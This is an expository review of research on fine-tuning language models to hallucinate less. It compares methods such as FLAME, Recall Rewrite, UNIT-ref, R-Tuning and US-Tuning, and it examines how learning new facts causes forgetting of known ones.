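A developer can let the base model write the training answers instead of measuring what it knows. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) came to this idea in *FLAME* through a small experiment on biographies. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on biographies that the base model had written from memory, and another on biographies it had written using retrieved documents. The documents raised the accuracy of the base model's biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%, but the copy trained on these better biographies was less accurate, at 35.7% compared with 37.9% for the other copy. The gap is small, but one would normally expect more accurate training answers to help.

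The effect was much larger in preference training. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer the document-based biographies to its own, its accuracy fell to 23.5%. Accuracy rose to 41.6% when they used only the model's own biographies and trained it to prefer the more accurate ones.

The full method, FLAME, must handle ordinary instructions as well as biographies, so a language model first sorts the prompts into those that need facts and those that don't. Prompts for stories or opinions keep their human answers. For each factual prompt, FLAME gives the base model five similar prompts with their human answers as examples, and the model then writes ten answers of its own. These replace the human answer in the training data.

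Llama 2 70B, trained with FLAME on 3,200 prompts from OASST1, reached 49.5% accuracy on biographies, compared with 44.7% after training on the human answers. The average biography had 19.5 errors instead of 26.8, and only about one fewer correct fact. In a separate test of general instructions, an automatic judge chose the FLAME model's answers 51.2% of the time, so the change reduced helpfulness little or not at all. Accuracy did not improve on a third test set, made up of factual prompts, where it was 54.2% with FLAME and 54.4% without it. FLAME also has a preference-training stage with a separate reward for accuracy, and the complete method beat standard training by 5.6 points on biographies.

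FLAME's weakness is that it treats everything the base model writes as something the model knows. If the model can only guess Jager's year of birth, the biography it writes for the training data will include a guess stated as fact.

Becker and colleagues designed Evidence Rewrite to remove such errors. The base model writes an answer and then expands it to make up for claims that will be removed later. GPT-4o-mini splits the longer answer into claims, checks each claim against passages from Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the supported ones. If too little is left, the new answer is a refusal. This removes false guesses but can keep lucky ones. For example, if the model gets a year right one time in five, its answer will pass the check whenever it is right. The method also removes true claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

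### Quizzing the base model on each claim

Recall Rewrite, also by Becker and colleagues, goes back to the human answers and tests the base model on them. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, splits each answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge. For every other claim it writes five differently worded questions. The base model answers each question twice, and gpt-5-mini marks each of the ten answers as implying the claim, contradicting it or being unrelated to it. A claim counts as known if it meets both of these conditions:

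- At least two of the five questions received an answer that implies the claim.
- At most two of the five questions received an answer that contradicts it.

A question can count towards both totals if its two answers disagree. The first condition guards against questions whose wording gives away the answer. The second allows one or two apparent contradictions per claim, because a vague question can have several right answers. Finally, gpt-5-mini removes the unknown claims from the human answer and leaves the rest unchanged, or writes a refusal if too little remains.

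One OASST1 answer correctly gives dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. Qwen3-4B-Base gave 27%, dark matter's share of all mass and energy, in all ten of its answers, so Recall Rewrite removed the figure and kept the definition of dark matter. In another case, the human answer correctly traced some lyrics to "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. The base model attributed them to U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so Recall Rewrite replaced the training answer with a refusal.

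The base model passed the test on 79% of the dataset's 39,853 claims that needed stored knowledge. Recall Rewrite removed the other 8,199, about 13% of all claims, and turned 302 of the 3,467 answers into refusals.

Some of these removals are mistakes. One removed claim was that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the base model's ten answers gave the right year, but the questions also asked for the city, and three answers got it wrong, so the claim failed. A similar claim about the capital moving from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596 passed because its questions mentioned Kraków. About 19% of the removed claims had no contradicting answer and failed only because too few answers clearly implied them.

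The rewriting step also introduces errors. Of the 302 refusals, 114 replaced answers that had at most a quarter of their knowledge claims removed, and 7 replaced answers that had none removed. One of those 7 answers was to a short logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food that day had eaten pizza. Such refusals were especially common for code. They may teach the model to decline questions it could have answered.

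### The methods compared on one base model

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on OASST1 with each method, using the same training settings. Each model then answered 500 Biography prompts and 500 WildHalu prompts. "Supported claims" is the total number across all of a model's answers, and "share" is the percentage of its claims that were supported, excluding refusals.

| Training answers | Biography: refusals | Supported claims | Share | WildHalu: refusals | Supported claims | Share |
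|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite, no expansion step | 14 | 2,453 | 37.8% | 4 | 6,344 | 79.2% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

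UNIT-cut performs better than its mid-table position suggests. Its biographies contain almost as many supported claims as the ordinary model's, but only about 6,100 unsupported claims instead of 9,000, as calculated from the shares. On WildHalu, it makes slightly more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones. It also hardly ever refuses, so declining difficult prompts can't explain the improvement.

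The two studies measure different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with Llama's large losses of informativeness under UNIT-cut. The informativeness judge does not score correctness, so a model that stops inventing details loses points even if it keeps every true one. This may explain some of Llama's loss. The base models and training data also differed, so Llama may have lost true details as well.

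Recall Rewrite has the highest share on both sets of prompts, but on Biography it produces only about half as many supported claims as the ordinary model. It declined half of the biographies, and much of its lead probably comes from leaving out the people it knew least about. Consistent with this, when Becker and colleagues limited the training data to 100 refusals instead of 302, the model declined 66 biographies and its share fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's. A stricter rule, which required three questions with two correct answers each, raised the share to 49.8% but removed nearly half of the knowledge claims from the training answers.

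UNIT-cut and Recall Rewrite removed different numbers of claims, used different models for rewriting and produced different numbers of refusals, so it is hard to say whether asking questions identifies a model's knowledge better than CCP does. UNIT-cut would probably be better for someone who wanted the biographies, while Recall Rewrite might suit someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

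FLAME did slightly worse than ordinary training on both sets, even though it had raised accuracy by almost 5 points in Lin and colleagues' own test. Becker and colleagues conclude that a model's own output is an unreliable guide to what it knows. Evidence Rewrite without the expansion step is essentially FLAME with a fact-check, and its results support this conclusion. It raised the share from 34.0% to 37.8% on Biography and from 73.0% to 79.2% on WildHalu, which suggests that false claims in the base model's answers were part of the problem. But the fact-check also shortened the training answers, and the resulting model produced less than half as many supported claims on Biography.

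Base model size probably explains much of the difference between the two FLAME results. A 4-billion-parameter model makes more mistakes than one with 70 billion, so its own answers are worse training material. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 53.1% on biographies before any fine-tuning, and the 7-billion-parameter model 39.1%. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on its own biographies didn't improve it either. But nobody has isolated the effect of size, because Becker and colleagues also changed the model family, the way prompts were sorted and the search for similar examples.

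None of the edited datasets brought the small model up to Qwen's official 4-billion-parameter assistant, which had 6,100 supported claims and a share of 60.5% on Biography. The official model had far more training, including later stages, so the gap doesn't show that editing is the wrong approach. More data alone didn't seem to help, since training on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction set, gave a share of only 34.4%. The edited datasets did little damage to the model's coding and maths.

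### The cost and the stronger teacher

Recall Rewrite cost Becker and colleagues $43.98 in fees for the 3,468 OASST1 examples, or about 1.3 cents each. Writing the questions took $27.64 and marking the answers another $10.92. The fees don't include running the base model to produce about 400,000 short answers. At the same rate, a dataset of a million examples would cost almost $13,000. A large developer could afford that, but the quiz has to be repeated for each new base model, because models differ in which questions they can answer. Becker and colleagues describe the method as more useful for diagnosis than as a complete method for preparing training data, and they say that larger datasets will need something cheaper. UNIT-cut avoids the questions and the sampled answers, though it still needs a capable model to write the new text.

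Depending on a stronger model also makes the results harder to interpret. The teacher determines what counts as a claim, when to refuse and how the new answer sounds. It sometimes changes things it shouldn't. In one programming answer, the base model failed the quiz on a claim about a Rust language feature, and gpt-5-mini rewrote the working code to avoid that feature. A teacher could also add facts that the small model hasn't learned, which is the problem Schulman expected.

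There is good evidence that the teacher's style doesn't fully explain Recall Rewrite's results, because the same pipeline produced all three versions of the data, which differed in their share of known claims. UNIT-cut has no equivalent check.

Other methods filter the training data instead of rewriting it, so they need no new text. *NOVA*, the method in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025), estimates how familiar the base model is with each training example and discards the unfamiliar ones. This also removes any familiar claims in the discarded examples.

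*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps the training answers as they are and changes how strongly the model learns from them. It uses labels that mark which sentences are factually risky. For each factual token in those sentences, training adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to that token, and weights it more heavily when the risk is higher. Before this weighting, the penalty is about 0.7 at a probability of 50% and 2.3 at 90%, so it mainly discourages high confidence. It applies only if the token is the model's first choice and would remain so after the intended reduction. The model should therefore become less sure of a risky fact without learning a different one in its place.

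The labels describe how well supported a sentence is, not whether the base model knows it, so a true but obscure fact could have a low risk score and still be unfamiliar to the model. Xu and colleagues report better factual scores than with ordinary instruction tuning, but the penalty worked best in small amounts because factual gains traded off against general ability.

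## Keeping the detail and teaching the model to state its doubt

Removing uncertain claims from training answers makes a model more truthful, but it also discards correct information. UNIT-cut deletes claims that the base model has low confidence in, yet most of them are probably true, since people wrote the original answers, often with documents in front of them. A model trained on the shortened answer about Paris learns to leave out the population, even when it would have given the right figure. If it gave the figure with a warning, the reader could look it up.

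Wu and colleagues make this case in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025), an early version of their study. Their second method, UNIT-ref, keeps every claim in the training answer and adds a "reflection" that lists the doubtful ones. The reflection supplies the hedging that annotators leave out, based on what that particular base model is unsure of.

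However, the training answers contain as many unfamiliar claims as before, so the model should make about as many false claims as it would after ordinary tuning. Wu and colleagues concede this and also note that the warnings may leave users with more facts to check.

### A list of doubts at the end of the answer

UNIT-ref picks out the uncertain claims in the same way as UNIT-cut, using claim-conditioned probability (CCP). The remaining steps are different:

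1. The original answer stays as it is, word for word.
2. A reflection section goes at the end and lists the answer's uncertain claims.
3. If there are more than ten, a general warning that most of the answer may be unreliable replaces the list. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would overwhelm the reader.
4. If there are none, the reflection expresses confidence in the whole answer.
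5. Instruction tuning runs as usual on the extended answers.

Each of these examples also comes with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. It tells the model to answer first and then list the claims it is unsure of. For a request for information about Paris, the model would learn to write something like this:

> Paris is the capital of France. It is home to the Eiffel Tower and has a population of 2 million.
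>
> Reflection: I am not sure about this part of my answer:
>
> 1. Paris has a population of 2 million.

Stories, code and maths problems keep their original answers, and their system prompt doesn't mention reflection. A developer could probably turn the reflections off by using that prompt, although Wu and colleagues don't test this.

They measured two things. To find out whether the extra task made the answers worse, they removed the reflections and scored what was left for truthfulness and informativeness. To find out whether the model flagged the right claims, they calculated a balanced accuracy:

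balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of uncertain claims flagged + share of certain claims left unflagged)

Suppose CCP rates 8 of the 20 claims in a biography as uncertain, and the reflection lists 4 of those 8 and 2 of the other 12. The model has flagged 50% of the uncertain claims and left 83% of the certain ones unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 67%. A model that flags everything or nothing scores 50%. The table gives the results for Llama 8B, with arrows running from ordinary tuning to UNIT-ref.

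| Training data | Truthfulness, Biography | Informativeness, Biography | Balanced accuracy, Biography | Balanced accuracy, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFRQA, 10% | 56.5 → 56.4 | 22.1 → 24.9 | 61.5 | 60.5 |
| LFRQA, 40% | 53.4 → 52.7 | 15.6 → 18.3 | 63.3 | 71.7 |
| LFRQA, 70% | 49.2 → 50.2 | 16.8 → 17.2 | 70.7 | 68.2 |
| LFRQA, 100% | 50.2 → 49.8 | 15.6 → 15.8 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| LIMA and 10% of LFRQA | 51.0 → 51.3 | 34.7 → 29.6 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
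| LIMA and 40% of LFRQA | 47.5 → 52.1 | 29.9 → 27.2 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| LIMA and 70% of LFRQA | 44.3 → 49.0 | 30.1 → 26.2 | 69.0 | 70.9 |
| LIMA and 100% of LFRQA | 46.8 → 45.9 | 26.3 → 24.2 | 68.9 | 70.1 |
| LIMA only | 44.4 → 44.8 | 50.0 → 54.6 | 50.9 | 52.6 |

Neither truthfulness nor informativeness changed significantly overall. Across both sets of prompts, truthfulness rose in nine comparisons and fell in nine. With so few comparisons, the test could easily miss a modest effect. Informativeness on Biography fell by 2 to 5 points in all four runs that combined LIMA with LFRQA, so learning to reflect may have made those answers slightly less informative. UNIT-cut lowered informativeness by 12 to 18 points in the same four runs, so UNIT-ref keeps much more of the detail.

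Whenever the training data included LFRQA, the model learned to recognise its own uncertainty to some extent, with a balanced accuracy of 59% to 72%. The claims it flagged were on average 0.10 to 0.19 more uncertain, on CCP's scale from 0 to 1, than those it didn't flag. These scores measure agreement with CCP, and agreement with the facts was much weaker.

### Why LIMA alone was not enough

With LIMA alone, the model flagged claims almost at random. On Biography, the claims it flagged were slightly less uncertain than those it left unflagged. Wu and colleagues expected this because only 171 of LIMA's examples are plain requests for information, and UNIT-ref leaves the rest unchanged. Adding a tenth of LFRQA, about 1,400 examples, raised balanced accuracy to 59% on Biography and 63% on WildHalu.

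The rule about ten claims may have made things worse. LIMA's answers contain about 44 claims on average, and a quarter of that is 11. If the 171 answers are typical of the dataset, many of them would have ended with the general warning, which doesn't identify the doubtful claims. LFRQA answers average only about nine claims, so their reflections would usually list two or three.

The LIMA-only model was also less truthful on WildHalu, scoring 67.6% compared with 77.4% after ordinary tuning on LIMA. This is the largest change in either direction in the 18 comparisons. It could be chance, but a developer with a small dataset can't assume that adding reflections is harmless.

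### Putting the doubt into the sentences

A list at the end sorts claims into two groups, so a fact that the model is 60% sure of may end up in the same group as a wild guess. Some methods instead have the model state its confidence within the answer. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B to use phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of..." and "I am certain that...".

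They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated predictions. Suppose someone reads a biography of Maja Jager and then estimates how likely it is that she was born in 1991. Across cases like this where readers estimate 30%, the claim should be true about three times in ten. This definition avoids having to decide what "probably" means, because only the reader's estimate counts.

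Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to include confidence statements in long answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that enable a user to give calibrated answers to related questions. Nobody has to sort the facts into known and unknown, because a misleading confidence statement earns a lower reward. In both automatic and human evaluations, the resulting model was significantly better calibrated than strong models tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

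Calibration alone doesn't make statements of confidence useful. If a model gets 40% of obscure birth years right, it could write "40%" beside each one and be perfectly calibrated, but the reader wouldn't know which years to check. UNIT-ref has the opposite weakness, since it flags particular claims but doesn't indicate how doubtful each one is.

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also trains models to express uncertainty in long answers. Wu and colleagues object that earlier work of this type, in which they include LoGU and linguistic calibration, doesn't show how to use human-written answers chosen for their helpfulness. They also object that these methods judge uncertainty by whether the model's answers are correct, while UNIT-ref measures it directly from token probabilities. The two approaches can give different results, because a model may guess correctly while uncertain or confidently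 repeat a common misconception. If the aim is to warn readers about errors, however, correctness is arguably the better thing to train on.

### Testing the model and training it on its failures

For short questions with a single answer, the usual approach is to test the model and then train it to express doubt about the questions it got wrong. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024), an early example, divides the training questions into known and unknown according to whether the model answers them correctly, then adds an expression of uncertainty to the answers to the unknown ones. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) also counts a fact as known if the model can produce the right answer, and it trains the model to state when it can't.

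*Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) lists results for both methods on tests of hallucination detection. The scores are average precisions, which are higher when a model's confident answers tend to be its correct ones. For Llama 2 7B, R-Tuning raised the score from 43.4% to 69.5% on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and from 38.6% to 55.6% on MMLU's exam questions, but only from 76.2% to 77.2% on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. Alignment for Honesty reached 88.1% on HaluEval, but with a 13-billion-parameter model, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

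Testing for correctness requires an answer key. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* does without one by measuring how much the model's answers vary in meaning. The usual way to compute semantic entropy is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

where p(group) is the probability of giving an answer from that group. If the model always gives 1989 as Jager's year of birth, the entropy is 0. If it divides its answers evenly among five years, the entropy is log 5, or about 1.6, and the model should learn to abstain. But the always-1989 model is consistently wrong, and this measure would leave its error alone.

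### Weighting examples by how well the model knows them

A model can also half-know a fact, which a simple division into known and unknown ignores. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) introduces knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, which uses a graded score instead. The base model answers each training question five times, and each time the prompt contains three different worked examples. A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, decides whether each answer matches the correct one. The number of matches determines how strongly the model learns from that example:

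training weight = (number of right answers + 1) ÷ 6

An example has a weight of 1 if the base model is right all five times and 1/6 if it is never right, in which case the correct answer also ends with a special "I don't know" token. Llama 3.2 3B was never right on 48% of the HaluEval questions, 67% of those in MedQA (medical exams) and 14% of those in SciQ (school science).

The resulting model still answers when it is uncertain. For example, it gives the same answer as the ordinary model, "Glasgow, Scotland", when asked where the host of the quiz show "Pressure Pad" was born, but adds the token to mark the answer as uncertain. Users who don't want the marks can suppress the token.

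The next table compares the method with R-Tuning, using the same base model and token for both. Ordinary tuning gave accuracies of 31.0% on HaluEval, 20.4% on MedQA and 62.7% on SciQ.

| Test questions | Method | Accuracy | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Flags that were on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 30.3% | 50.2% | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| HaluEval | Knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 11.4% | 56.1% | 92.1% |
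| MedQA | R-Tuning | 19.7% | 75.3% | 89.6% | 82.9% |
| MedQA | Knowledge-weighted | 18.5% | 21.6% | 51.1% | 91.2% |
| SciQ | R-Tuning | 64.6% | 44.4% | 73.7% | 47.6% |
| SciQ | Knowledge-weighted | 62.6% | 3.7% | 22.2% | 78.3% |

R-Tuning flags so many answers that its flags don't tell the reader much. On MedQA, it flagged three-quarters of the right answers. About 80% of its answers on that dataset were wrong, so random flags would have been on wrong answers 80% of the time, compared with 83% for R-Tuning's flags. The knowledge-weighted model's flags are much more reliable, but it places far fewer of them, and on SciQ it left nearly four in five wrong answers unflagged. On balanced accuracy, calculated from the two middle columns, the knowledge-weighted model scores higher on HaluEval (72% to 70%) and MedQA (65% to 57%), while R-Tuning scores higher on SciQ (65% to 59%). The better method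 therefore depends on whether a missed error or a false alarm does more harm.

Most of the gain probably comes from how the method chooses which examples to mark. It tests the model five times and marks only what the model never gets right. The graded weights seem to matter less. With the same marks but equal weights, the model flagged 22.3% of its right answers on HaluEval, compared with 50.2% for R-Tuning. The graded weights lowered the model's rate further, to 11.4%. The other two sets of questions show the same pattern.

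Results from other versions of the method support keeping the detail. When the token replaced the whole training answer, accuracy on MedQA fell from 18.5% to 7.5%, because the model withheld many answers that would have been right. When the token came before the answer instead of after it, the model flagged 26.8% of its right answers on HaluEval instead of 11.4%. If the model writes its answer first, that answer can affect whether it expresses doubt, which is an argument for putting UNIT-ref's reflection at the end as well.

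### Questions that a supplied text can't answer

All these methods have to estimate what a model knows, and the estimate can be wrong. One way to avoid this is to ask about a supplied text, which either contains the answer or doesn't. Li and colleagues developed US-Tuning (short for "uncertainty" and "sensitivity") to train models on such questions. They took sets of closely related questions, each with its own passage, and swapped the passages. A question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might be paired with a passage about the 1905 theory of the effect. The passage looks relevant but lacks the answer, so the model should reply "Not Provided".

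In the first stage of US-Tuning, the model reads a question and a passage and learns to output only "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". This training makes it better at noticing that an answer is missing, but also too cautious. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 79.3% to 52.4%.

The obvious fix is to train the model on ordinary question answering. Li and colleagues tried this with HotpotQA, whose questions all come with enough supporting text. Accuracy on answerable questions recovered, but accuracy on unanswerable ones fell to 20.9%. The model could still tell sufficient passages from insufficient ones about two-thirds of the time. Li and colleagues think it had learned to ignore the instruction to reply "Not Provided", because following that instruction never made any difference during training.

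The second stage of US-Tuning therefore trains the model to follow instructions. It uses 300 HotpotQA questions, all answerable, and adds a random extra instruction to each, such as a required tense, length or format. GPT-4 writes an answer, checks whether it followed every instruction and tries again until it has. The smaller model then trains on the record of this process.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Accuracy, answerable questions | Accuracy, unanswerable questions |
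|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| First stage only | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| First stage, then ordinary question answering | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Second stage only | 84.8% | 59.0% |
| Both stages | 79.7% | 93.0% |

Neither stage achieves this result alone. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies was 85.8% after both stages, compared with 81.6% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4. On answerable questions, wrong answers fell from 8.5% to 1.4% of the total while abstentions rose from 12.2% to 18.9%, so the model mostly replaced wrong answers with unnecessary refusals. Keeping the answer and adding a warning avoids this problem, but it would make little sense here, because any answer to an unanswerable question would have to come from outside the text.

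Results for other models were weaker. Gemma 3 12B went from 57.4% to 79.9% on unanswerable questions but lost almost 10 points on answerable ones. The test also favours US-Tuning, because the first-stage training questions came from the same source as the test questions. Alignment for Honesty, which trains on questions without a supplied text, left Llama 2's harmonic mean unchanged at 67.2%. Recognising a gap in memory and recognising a gap in a passage may be fairly separate skills, although US-Tuning somewhat improved results on questions without a text.

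### Training on terms that don't exist

In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) invent terms that no model could know, so they don't have to test what the model knows. Their dataset, HypoTermInstruct, contains 11,151 questions and uses 676 invented terms, such as "information cascade flux". To make sure the terms were not in use, they searched for them on Google, Bing and Brave and in Dolma, a large public collection of pretraining text. These checks were stricter than those for an earlier version of the dataset, and eliminated 233 of its 909 terms.

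Many of the questions combine an invented term with a real one. One asks how bad publicity affects a company's reputation "in the midst of an information cascade flux". A capable model, told in advance which term is unknown, writes a training answer that explains what publicity is and then states that it has no information about information cascade flux. This keeps the useful part of the answer, much as UNIT-ref keeps an answer and adds a warning. Other questions in the dataset contain only real terms and have ordinary answers, so that the model being trained doesn't learn to claim ignorance every time.

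Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel trained four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each with 100 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. They ran each combination twice, once on 68,856 ordinary instruction examples and once with 8,961 of those (13%) replaced by HypoTermInstruct examples, for a total of 800 runs. This design makes it unlikely that one lucky choice of settings explains the results. The table gives the median change between paired runs, in points. The first column shows the change in score on questions with invented terms that were not in the training data.

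| Starting model | Invented terms | FActScore | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

Gemma got much better at flagging invented terms as unknown, while Llama barely improved. The tuned models still discussed real terms about as readily as before. Explicit refusals rose by at most 1.8 points, and answers that ignored the term altogether became rarer.

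The loss of safety was significant only for the base models. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the models learned to decline when uncertain and to be as helpful as possible otherwise. The dataset has no examples of refusing harmful requests, and a model often knows how to answer them. The researchers expect later safety training to reverse the loss, but they didn't test this.

Their main claim is that the models learned a general tendency to detect gaps in their knowledge. The gains in FActScore, which depends on facts about real people, are consistent across the four starting models but less than a point. In one pair of biographies of the singer Liam Payne, both models wrongly called him an actor. The ordinary model then added a made-up film career, while the other stopped after 12 facts instead of 49. This example isn't typical, because it comes from the pair of runs with the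 largest difference in scores.

The models' internal activations offer more evidence, but it is ambiguous. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel trained simple classifiers on these activations and found that the classifiers could more easily tell real terms from invented ones after the models were trained on HypoTermInstruct. The direction that separated real from invented terms was almost at right angles to the one that separated easy from hard questions. They take this as a sign that the model can learn humility without losing knowledge. It could also mean that spotting a made-up term has little to do with judging whether one knows the answer to a real question. An invented term is an extreme case of an unfamiliar one, and a model might learn to recognise odd combinations of words without becoming more doubtful about the birth year of a real archer. Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions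 are usually close to right angles anyway, so the result is weak evidence for either interpretation.

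## The case that learning new facts damages old ones

Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuned models also got wrong some questions they used to answer correctly, which a habit of guessing doesn't explain. Kaplan and colleagues argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that new facts interfere with the stored facts that most resemble them.

Kaplan and colleagues define hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. If a model placed Milan in Italy before fine-tuning and places it in Greece afterward, that error counts as a hallucination. The false birthday for Maja Jager would not count if the model could not give the correct date before fine-tuning. They also call these errors factual forgetting, which is the clearer name.

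### The loss of known facts

Kaplan and colleagues recreated Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The questions covered four relations, such as which country a place is in and what language a work is in. They trained the model on 8,000 facts it had always got right before training and 8,000 it had never got right. The test set contained other facts that the base model always got right.

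In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test set peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and accuracy fell to 78%. The decline levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%, much as in the original experiment. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them.

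Accuracy fell further, from 64% to 43%, on facts that the model had got right with some prompts but not others. But for facts that the base model almost never produced, accuracy was higher after ordinary tuning (about 14%) than after training on known facts alone (4% to 5%). Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on easy facts makes the hardest ones less accessible. If so, removing unfamiliar claims from training answers could have a similar effect.

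### Invented cities and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes. The model might be learning to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts, as Schulman expected. It might be running out of capacity to store facts. Or new facts might disturb old ones that have similar internal representations.

To separate these causes, they trained the model on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 invented places, each assigned at random to a real country. In one condition, the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", which combines pieces of "Bergamo" and "Pasadena". In the other, the names were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both conditions.

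Accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with a million city-like names, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every scale. A habit of guessing can't explain this difference, because both conditions rewarded the model for answering the same number of unfamiliar questions. Limited capacity was also an unlikely cause at this scale, since a million choices among a couple of hundred countries amount to only about a megabyte of information.

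Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of identifiers. They measured how similar each type of name was to real city names in the base model, then trained on 10,000 facts of each type.

| Names of invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
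| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more similar the names were, the more the model forgot, while the answers mattered much less. When Kaplan and colleagues used invented country names or codes as the answers, the model still lost 38 to 41 points after training on a million city-like names, and about 4 after training on a million identifiers.

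They describe the overlap as semantic, but the name Bergadena is also spelled like real place names, so the experiment can't separate the effect of meaning from that of spelling. Dang and colleagues varied the wording of reasoning questions instead of the names. After training on new facts in one task, accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning in different words. This suggests surface resemblance could account for much of the damage.

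### The associative-memory account

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues model the network's factual knowledge as an associative memory. Each subject x has a key, kₓ, which is the vector that represents it inside the network. Each answer y has its own vector, u_y. The memory W stores every fact by adding together the products of the keys and their answers:

W = Σ u_answer(x) kₓᵀ

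The score of answer y for subject x is u_yᵀ W kₓ, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Because all the facts share one memory, and their keys are not fully independent, writing one fact slightly changes the scores for others. When the model takes a training step on a new fact with answer a, the score of answer y for an old subject changes by

change = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

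Here η is the learning rate, and the angle brackets measure how much two vectors point the same way. The middle term compares answer y with the direction training pushes the output. In that term, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last term is the overlap between the new and old subjects.

Suppose the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. Bergadena's key overlaps heavily with Milan's, so the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan. One such update is unlikely to matter, but after thousands of them, towards many different countries, the score of some wrong country may overtake Italy's for Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb46ee" is in Greece requires an equally large update, but it has little effect on Milan because the keys overlap less.

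Adding up the pushes gives an approximate probability that the model forgets a given fact:

P(forget) ≈ g(m ÷ (η√(S/d)))

g falls as its input rises. The margin m is the right answer's original lead over the next best answer, d is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old subject. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and their similarity to old ones. It should also be worse for facts with small margins, which fits the larger losses on half-known facts.

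The formula fits the measured similarities less well. At face value, similarities of 0.71 and 0.45 imply that a city-like name adds only about 2.5 times as much to S as an identifier does. A million identifiers should then do far more damage than 10,000 city-like names, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the city-like names. Part of the similarity may come from a component that nearly all names share. Pushes along that component would mostly cancel, because the new places were spread evenly across countries. Kaplan and colleagues present their account as qualitative, and it is probably best read as an explanation of why similarity matters.

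### Whether the old facts are gone

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors may reflect damaged recall. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, had already proposed that performance often falls because a model becomes less able to apply its knowledge to the task, even though it keeps that knowledge.

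In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced both kinds of forgetting in one experiment. They trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts resembled those of only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and then slowly declined.

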